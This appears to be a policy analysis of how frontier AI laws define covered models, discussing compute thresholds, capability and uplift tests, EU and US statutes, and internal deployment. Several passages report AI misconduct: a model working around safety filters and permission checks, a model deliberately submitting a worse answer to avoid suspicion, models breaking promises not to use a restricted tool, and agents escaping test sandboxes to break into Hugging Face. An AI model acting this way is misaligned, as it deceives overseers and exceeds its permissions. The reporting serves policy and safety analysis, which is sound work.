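Escape from human control is harder to test for, because it depends partly on the model's surroundings. The threat model in Anthropic's system card concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal their actions. The last condition is an ability of the model, but the first two depend on how the lab uses it, so a lab could move a model across this threshold by changing its permissions.

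Testers measure concealment by giving a model a secret side task and checking whether a monitor notices. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at this and at controlling the content of its written reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks disabled. It did so to finish the user's task, not for any goal of its own.

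A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It found no such doubling with Mythos 5.1, and staff who used the model every day did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic no longer ran its older automated tests, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. To check these conclusions, a regulator would have to study how fast the company's research is going and what its staff do. Those are facts about the company more than about the model, and Anthropic redacted many of the relevant measurements from its public risk report.

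### One trial, from the tasks to the threshold

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounts. It was unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to get results in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates.

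The researchers chose tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. Building a virus from its genetic sequence involves growing cells, assembling DNA and getting the cells to produce the virus, so these were the three core tasks. Participants also practised measuring small volumes of liquid and had to measure RNA. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, and participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Each task had an objective pass mark. In cell culture, for example, participants had to grow the cells through three rounds, with at least 85 percent alive in the last two. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

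The next step was elicitation, or bringing out what the models could do. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. One group could then use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI however they liked, with the safety classifiers switched off. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of the group never uploaded an image. The trial therefore measured what beginners get out of a model, which may be less than practised users would get.

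The comparison group had the internet but no language models. This group is essential because some beginners will manage the work with search engines and videos alone. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

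Setting a threshold for these scores requires deciding how much help is too much. Hong and colleagues did not set one, but suppose a statute defined "significant help" as doubling a beginner's chance of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both no help and more than a doubling, so a regulator could not tell whether the models met the threshold.

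The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have been a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A much larger trial could narrow the range, but this one took eight weeks in a laboratory, and the paper appeared six months later, when newer models were available.

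A different set of tasks can also reverse the finding. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that beginners with models outperformed both beginners with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer. A law that required an "uplift study" without specifying the tasks would leave the most important choice to the lab.

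### A general index as the line

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. As a legal trigger, it has some advantages over training compute and specific tests. It reflects improvements from reinforcement learning and better data, which a count of operations mostly misses. A developer cannot lower the score much by doing badly on one test, and regulators can publish the results without giving anyone instructions for an attack. An early draft of California's SB 1047 used a similar trigger, covering models expected to perform as well on general benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

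The score is imprecise. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the company's own version of the index, with a 95 percent range from 158.20 to 169.00. If a law set its line at 165, the model would probably be below it but could easily be above, so the drafter would have to specify whether doubt counts for or against the developer. The drafter would also have to name the body that calculates the score, because Anthropic has its own version, and the edition that counts, because the index has to add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

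General ability is also only loosely related to any particular danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. An index of general ability would rank the first far above the second and not reflect the risk of using them together.

An index score could therefore serve as a trigger, especially as a second way to catch capable models that fall under the compute threshold. It would work poorly as a standard, because a developer cannot tell from a score of 165 whether it needs filters for virology questions or better monitoring of its agents. Anthropic uses the index more narrowly, comparing each new model with the trend to see whether progress is speeding up. An error of a few points matters less for that purpose.

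### What a low score can hide

A capability evaluation can prove that a model is able to do something, but proving that it is unable is harder, because a poor result may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, because refusals would have lowered the scores, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. The company says that even researchers with long experience of language models are prone to error when trying to get the most scientific help out of one. A law that uses test results should therefore specify the effort behind them, including whether safeguards were off and how experienced the testers were.

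Test results also depend on how much inference compute the model is allowed. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on cyber tasks, far more than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

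AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the rate rises steadily with each doubling and the legal threshold is 20 percent, the model crosses it at about 14 million tokens. Labs would therefore report the same model as below the threshold if they tested with 10 million tokens and above it if they tested with 20 million. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since an average attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost around $10. AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity.

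The scaffold around the model has a similar effect. AISI uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that these restrictions understate what models can do. It keeps them because, without the token limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can handle. To compare models over the years, a regulator needs a test with a fixed, modest set-up. Measuring the danger requires a separate test with the strongest set-up available.

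Test results can also go out of date while a model keeps the same name. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development. The new checkpoint captured the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, chance could explain some of the difference, but in 3 of 10 attempts the new checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that the older one had never finished.

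More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and hold back. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case disclosed by Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the model were bad at controlling its written reasoning.

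Bullock and colleagues note that a capability threshold suits rules on release better than rules on development, because even a perfect test would generally come after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the most worrying traits, such as deceiving the developer, are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure and may still change. Labs can reduce the delay by testing snapshots during training, as Anthropic does. But duties that start earlier, such as protecting the weights from theft during training, still need a trigger like compute or spending.

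### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applied only to developers whose models had shown a dangerous capability, developers would have a perverse incentive to avoid investigating their models and disclosing what they find. A lab that found such a capability would take on new duties that it could have avoided by not looking. They consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on the labs for most of what it knows about the dangers. In their view, a main purpose of frontier regulation is to produce that knowledge, so it makes little sense to apply the law only after somebody has it.

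The usual reply is to require testing and to choose which developers must test by something other than their models' capabilities. Anthropic's framework, for example, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for the four dangers, publish a summary of the results and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold for coverage may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

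This answers the objection to the trigger, since ignorance no longer keeps a company outside the law. But a lab still gains by testing weakly if a bad result would delay a launch or require expensive safeguards, and the token example shows how easily it could do so without lying. A lab that truthfully reports a test with a small budget could not be fined for false statements. The duty to test therefore has to cover the quality of the test, which is the main reason to involve outside testers.

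If a law required precautions above the compute threshold but let developers drop them once testing showed they were unnecessary, as Heim and Koessler proposed, labs would have an incentive to test. But they would be looking for evidence of safety, and a weak test would still give them the result they wanted, so the regulator would need to be able to reject weak tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for capability triggers. They accept that a law, if drafted cautiously, might one day impose requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities or propensities. Such a rule would be useful when a small company falls below both the compute and spending thresholds, because outsiders could discover the danger even if the company had not looked for it.

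### What a model tends to do

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Two models may be equally capable of deceiving their developer even if only one ever does. Regulators have good reason to care about the difference, especially for loss of control, which can happen without a human attacker.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied one such propensity, which they call reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The developer hopes the model will learn the intended behaviour, but it may instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

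*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the work, explains the method. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that required a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

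The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it was trained on the documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty.

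The researchers also tested the method, with simpler coding preferences, on models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. In one of these, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second showed a much smaller change, which matched its makers' view that it had picked up the habit less strongly. The method seems to measure something real, at least in models without safety training.

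It would still be hard to write a law around it. One successful attack is enough to prove that a model can attack, but honesty can't be proved even by a hundred honest answers, because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes that honesty earns a good grade. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognized they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences as a trap and chose the user's side. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. An outside inspector could do the same only with permission to retrain copies of the model.

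A drafter would also have to specify which situations count. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with context, so a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Nobody has established how large a gap is dangerous. Enforcement could make the problem worse. If a regulator ordered a lab to reduce the gap, the lab might train the model on the test until it passed, and the model might learn only that this behaviour now earns a better grade.

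For now, a law can more easily require labs to look for and disclose bad propensities than prohibit them. It can also impose duties based on what a model has done. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report any case in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An official can apply that rule to a particular event without measuring the model's general character, but the developer has to catch the deception first.

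## How a law defines the models it covers

After choosing tests such as training compute or dangerous capabilities, a drafter has to combine them into one definition. Joining two tests with "or" widens a law, because a model only has to meet one of them, while "and" narrows it. California's legislators switched from "or" to "and" in 2024 while working on SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom then vetoed. The main compute threshold stayed the same, but the early version would have covered training runs below it as methods improved, while the final version would have stopped covering some runs above it as computing got cheaper.

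| Definition | Models it covers |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition (2023, revoked) | Trained on broad data, *and* with at least tens of billions of parameters, *and* useful in many contexts, *and* very good at seriously dangerous tasks or easy to modify so that they are |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test | Above 10²⁶ operations, *or* above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data |
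| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Above 10²⁶, *or* with enough compute to expect the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Above 10²⁶, *and* with a training cost above $100 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose, *and* either as capable as the most advanced models (presumed above 10²⁵) *or* equivalent to them by decision of the European Commission |
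| California SB 53 | Foundation models, *and* above 10²⁶ |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | The same as SB 53 |

### What "and" and "or" do

The main definition in President Biden's executive order covered only models that met all its requirements. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters would have been too small to qualify, however dangerous it was. A model that met the other requirements qualified if it performed well at dangerous tasks or someone could easily modify it to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards against such uses.

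Applying a definition like that takes judgment, so the order directed the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and provided an interim test to use until then. Bullock and colleagues point out that meeting the interim compute threshold was both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to be covered.

SB 1047 began with the same number, and its May 2024 version added an alternative test based on expected performance. Because this test always used a 2024 model for comparison, the amount of compute needed to meet it would have fallen every year as algorithms improved. But the test depended on the performance one could expect from a given amount of compute, so a small model that performed surprisingly well might not have been covered.

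After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this alternative and added a cost floor of $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, whether they owned or rented their chips. At first the floor would have changed nothing, since training with 10²⁶ operations already cost more than that. But if it cost $200 million and the price of computing halved every two years, then after four years a developer could have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations without exceeding the floor.

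If a law joins two tests with "or", it misses a dangerous model only when both tests miss it, but it covers a harmless model when either test is wrong about it. Joining them with "and" makes the law more likely to miss dangerous models and less likely to cover harmless ones. So "or" suits light duties such as filing a notice, and the case for "and" is stronger when the law demands an annual audit or allows a regulator to halt training.

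### A presumption in place of a fixed line

Under the EU AI Act, the legal question is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute only creates a presumption that they do.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how developers notify the Commission about a model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer should estimate its compute before the large training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue in the notification that the model will not match the most advanced ones, using evidence such as forecast benchmark scores. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a risk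 that still exists. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments.

The presumption becomes easier to rebut as the frontier advances, because the level that counts as "most advanced" rises. Bullock and colleagues put the most capable models of 2024 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a model just over the European threshold was then close to the frontier. A new model with the same compute and ordinary methods would now be well behind, and its developer could cite that gap to rebut the presumption.

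The criteria for designating a model below the threshold include its number of parameters, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people use it. A designated developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons.

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations already meets the Act's first condition if it matches the best models, without any decision by the Commission. But until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, only compute above that threshold creates a duty to notify. A developer could therefore be subject to all the systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission of the model.

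All of this applies only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's rough test, a model normally qualifies as one if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech would meet that test but not qualify, because it performs only one narrow task. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set no compute threshold for what counts as a foundation model.

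### Company size as a further test

The American laws use company size to decide how much each developer has to do. A size tier applies only to developers that have already met the compute test.

In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have their own revenue tiers.

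The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, rechecked on the first of every month. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a very large one has more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion, respectively. Every frontier developer would report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model it deploys. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

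The two laws can disagree about the same company. Imagine three that have each trained one model above 10²⁶ operations:

- A start-up earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI. It is large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California.
- A retailer earns $50 billion a year and spends $300 million a year on AI. It is large in California, but its spending comes to only $900 million over 36 months, so it isn't large under the federal bill.
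- A research lab spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing. It is not large under either.

The third case is the most troubling, because a lab with no customers can still have one of the most capable models. The federal bill's upper tiers require a lab to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so they exclude such a lab no matter how much it spends. Anthropic's proposed framework requires only one of the two, so it would cover the lab based on spending alone.

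### What counts as one model

A compute threshold applies to a model, so a law that uses one has to define where one model ends and the next begins. The *Great American AI Act* (2026), the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, defined a model as the set of weights that make up a particular mathematical function. Read literally, that means every round of retraining produces a new model, since retraining changes the weights. The FRONTIER Act dropped this wording in July and borrowed a general definition of AI from an existing federal statute. SB 53 calls a model "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate output, which could describe a whole product as well as a single neural network.

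#### Updates by the same developer

The European Commission defines a model broadly. A model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and whatever the developer later does with the result, before or after release, is part of the same model. A chat assistant, a version for programmers and next year's update could all be one model if they come from one run. The main advantage of this approach is that a developer can't turn a version into a new model by renaming it. But versions of one model can have very different abilities, and a single risk assessment done at launch would soon be out of date, so the Commission expects assessment to continue throughout the model's life.

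SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also add the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A model could therefore become a frontier model months after its release.

The federal bill's list of what to count ends with "other substantial modification", but its definition of that term concerns how a developer deploys a frontier model. One of the definition's examples, releasing weights, takes no training compute. The definition also applies only to frontier models, while the count has to begin with a model that may not be a frontier model yet. SB 53 avoids these problems by using a different phrase, "material modifications", in the count.

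The same definition determines when a developer has to publish a new report on a model it has already deployed. The report is due for a model that "is new or includes a substantial modification". Suppose a lab retrains a model, makes it much better at finding software flaws, and offers it through the same service with the same features. Because the lab deploys it the same way, the update may not be a substantial modification. The bill doesn't define "model", so it is also unclear whether the retrained model is "new". The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security should make this one of the first cases to settle in the criteria for substantial modifications.

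#### Distilled and merged copies

The Commission's guidelines specify in much more detail which compute counts. If a developer trains on non-public text generated by a model, it has to count the compute used to generate that text, including any samples it discarded. If it merges the weights of several models, it has to add up the compute used to train all of them. It doesn't have to count evaluations, failed experiments, or the compute used to train the parent of a distilled model.

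These rules treat merging and distillation very differently, though the two shortcuts are similar. A developer that merges two models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each gets a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the European threshold. A developer that distils a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations counts only the compute used to train the student and to generate the larger model's text for it. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. A parent's training contributes to what its student can do, so the exception for distillation is hard to reconcile with that rule. The exception may exist for practical reasons, since a developer that distils a rival's model often can't know how much compute the rival used.

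Another exception covers compute that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". This partly resolves a puzzle that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, in which a lab uses a covered model to discover a better design and then trains a smaller successor with it. The earlier compute doesn't count if human researchers learned the lesson, but the exception doesn't fit if one AI found the design and another applied it, which is an increasingly common way to do research.

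The guidelines also allow a developer's estimate to be off by 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith estimate 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a model when the true figure was slightly above the threshold.

#### Fine-tunes by someone else

A law has to specify who is responsible for a model after an outsider modifies it. The Commission treats the outsider as the provider, the party with a developer's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

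For an original trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, that comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Outsiders often don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. In that case, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. This substitute is much stricter for the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a business that knows this can use up to 10²⁶ before becoming its provider, but if the developer keeps the figure secret and the business can't estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴.

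The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. Yet removing the refusals from an open-weight model can take very little fine-tuning, and may change the risk more than a large amount of ordinary training would. Whoever did this might be a provider under the Commission's broader standard but would not be one under the numerical test, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents as decisive. Leaving them out is probably sensible, because a hobbyist is not going to run a programme of safety evaluations. In practice, the original developer has to anticipate such changes. The guidelines shift responsibility to the modifier above one third partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee what modifications of that size will do, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

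The final version of SB 1047 would have used an absolute figure, covering a fine-tune of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. An absolute figure is simple, and an outsider can apply it without knowing anything about the original model. The Commission prefers a relative figure because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so the same modification could meet an absolute threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

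#### Systems of many models

Many products now pass work between several models, but none of these definitions clearly adds up those models' compute. The EU Act distinguishes a model from the system around it and applies the compute threshold to each model. The guidelines also leave out helper models used during training, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a company connects ten models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 2 × 10²⁶. Since SB 53 describes a model as a "system", a California official could argue that all ten together are one model above the threshold. A court would probably disagree, because the law counts operations in "the original training run", and the singular suggests one network.

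### Four invented systems

Four hypothetical systems show how differently the definitions work. A large lab trains the first with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only in-house. The lab then distils it into a second model, counted at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which performs nearly as well as the first and goes on sale. A small firm publishes the weights of the third, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider fine-tunes the third with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations and releases the result as the fourth. The last three are available in Europe.

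| System | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, 3 × 10²⁶ | **Unclear.** Above the threshold, but the duties fall on those who place a model on the market, and only some internal use counts as that | Covered from the start of training | Covered from the start of training |
| Distilled, 5 × 10²⁴ | **Unclear.** No presumption, but it may belong to the parent model or be as capable as the most advanced; the Commission could designate it | Below the threshold; **unclear** if the lab made it by altering the parent's own weights | As SB 53 |
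| Open-weight, 4 × 10²⁵, small firm | Presumed to pose systemic risk; the firm can contest this | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outsider's fine-tune, adding 2 × 10²⁵ | The outsider becomes the provider, with the same presumption | Not covered, at 6 × 10²⁵ in total | Not covered, at 6 × 10²⁵ in total |

The distilled model is the most worrying of the four, since the public can use it and it can do nearly everything the unreleased one can. The American definitions leave it out unless the lab made it by cutting down the parent's weights and retraining what was left. In that case the lab arguably modified "a preceding foundation model", and the parent's 3 × 10²⁶ operations count toward its total. Two distilled models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal status because of how they were made. The lab is a frontier developer either way, but the federal bill's safety framework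 applies to its frontier models, and the distilled model may not be one. The capability alternative in the first version of SB 1047 was meant to cover models like this.

In Europe, a distilled model could count as part of its parent, because the Commission treats all of a developer's work downstream of a pretraining run as part of one model. But the rules on counting compute treat a distilled model as separate and leave its parent's training out of its total. The Commission's guidelines don't reconcile the two approaches.

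The small firm, by contrast, owes nothing under the American laws but has the full set of systemic-risk duties in Europe unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Publishing the weights doesn't remove those duties, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

The outsider's fine-tune looks simple only because the total stays below 10²⁶. If the original model had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the outsider's 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the result would seem to be a frontier model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. Neither the original firm nor the outsider used that much alone, so on the most natural reading there would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act says only that the entity "has trained, or initiated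 the training of" a frontier model with that much compute, which might include the outsider.

Under that reading, once an open-weight model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, every fine-tune of it does too, because the count includes the original run. A student who spent an afternoon adapting one and put the result online could be a frontier developer who must publish a report and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Courts would probably resist that outcome, but the drafters could prevent it by adding a minimum size for fine-tunes, as both SB 1047 and the Commission did.

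### Who may change the numbers

Thresholds based on computing power have gone out of date before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues report that the controls were then ineffective at best for several years.

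Some definitions adjust on their own. The EU's compares models with the most advanced ones, so it changes as the frontier moves. A law could also cover models because they are unfamiliar, as American chemicals law does with any substance not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Models would then leave the category as regulators came to understand them, though someone would have to decide when that had happened.

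For fixed numbers, the law has to give somebody the power to change them:

- In the EU, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold in either direction and add benchmarks and other indicators.
- SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027. The $100 million floor was in the statute, so the agency could have lowered the compute figure and still not reached a dangerous model that was cheap to train.
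- SB 53 writes its numbers into the statute, and its definitions give no agency the power to change them.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them.

Legislatures can amend their laws, sometimes quickly. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" regulation changed parts of the AI Act from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026), two years after the Act entered into force. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, so it would be unwise to count on it to amend one quickly.

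#### Limits on American agencies

An American agency that wants to change a definition normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days. The process takes between several months and several years. A White House office reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The FRONTIER Act requires the ordinary procedure and adds a delay of at least 180 days before a new threshold takes effect. The largest training runs have recently grown about fourfold a year. If that growth continued and the procedure took a year, they would be about eight times as large by the end of the 180-day delay.

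The agency's definition also has to survive a challenge in court. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself what "small" means.

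Congress can avoid most of this by giving an agency explicit power to define a term. The FRONTIER Act does so for "substantial modification", so the Under Secretary's criteria would be fairly likely to survive a court challenge. Its rulemaking section doesn't give the Under Secretary explicit power to decide how training compute is counted. If a lab left synthetic data out of its total and stayed below 10²⁶, the Under Secretary could object, but a judge would not have to accept that view. This is one drawback of keeping the bill's rulemaking authority narrow, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it.

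A law that only told an agency to regulate whatever models seem dangerous would be vulnerable to two legal challenges. The first is that the Constitution bars Congress from handing over its legislative power. Courts have long been satisfied if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but some justices want a stricter test. The second is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. It requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

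#### A threshold that can only rise

A law could reasonably let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The number of models above 10²⁶ operations is growing quickly, so developers are most likely to need relief for models that are no longer at the frontier. Small firms would also know that no official could unexpectedly bring them under the law, and the industry would have little reason to sue over a rule that removes duties.

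The bill's own criteria can favor lowering the compute threshold. They require the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. But an Under Secretary who concluded that 10²⁵ was the right number could not adopt it. The bill requires a review at least every two years, but only of whether an increase is warranted.

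States might not be able to fill the gap. The bill would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. If California then wrote a law for distilled models below 10²⁶, the models' developers would argue that federal law had displaced it. California could answer that a model below the federal threshold isn't "frontier AI". It is hard to predict who would win, and the prospect of years of litigation might deter a state from passing such a law.

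A mistaken increase would also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁷ and models just below it turned out to be dangerous, going back to 10²⁶ would look like a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorise. Repealing the regulation might restore the original number, since agencies can generally repeal their own rules, but a developer could contest that too. A careful official would therefore hesitate to raise the threshold even with good reason, and harmless models would stay under the law for longer. Companies just above the threshold would have a strong reason to lobby for an increase, while the Under Secretary would have no authority under the bill to grant anyone a decrease.

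These decisions would fall to an official who also has to write the framework rules, license the outside assessors and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists these tasks and notes that the bill provides for the official's position in a single line among its definitions. The threshold provisions also need editing, because they cite lettered subsections of a section whose definitions are numbered. When Congress corrects this, it could also let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold within fixed limits, such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Small developers would still know the lowest threshold that could ever apply to them.

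## Training and use inside the lab before release

A law can define well which models it covers and still apply to them too late. If its duties begin at release, a lab has no duties during the months when engineers train, test and use a model internally, and never has any for a model it doesn't release. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of a model inside a lab.

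A finished model is as capable before its release as after. It can already damage other people's computers if it escapes its test environment, a thief can copy its weights, and engineers can use it to build a more powerful successor. Release may also become a less reliable sign of when a model starts to matter. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between the models labs use and the models they sell to widen. To release a model, a lab has to build filters and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud companies and deal with lawyers, none of which helps its own research. A lab that values a model mostly for building the next one might stop releasing its best work, and a rule tied to release would then never apply to that work.

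### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a test. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the trouble to a research model that the company never intended to release.

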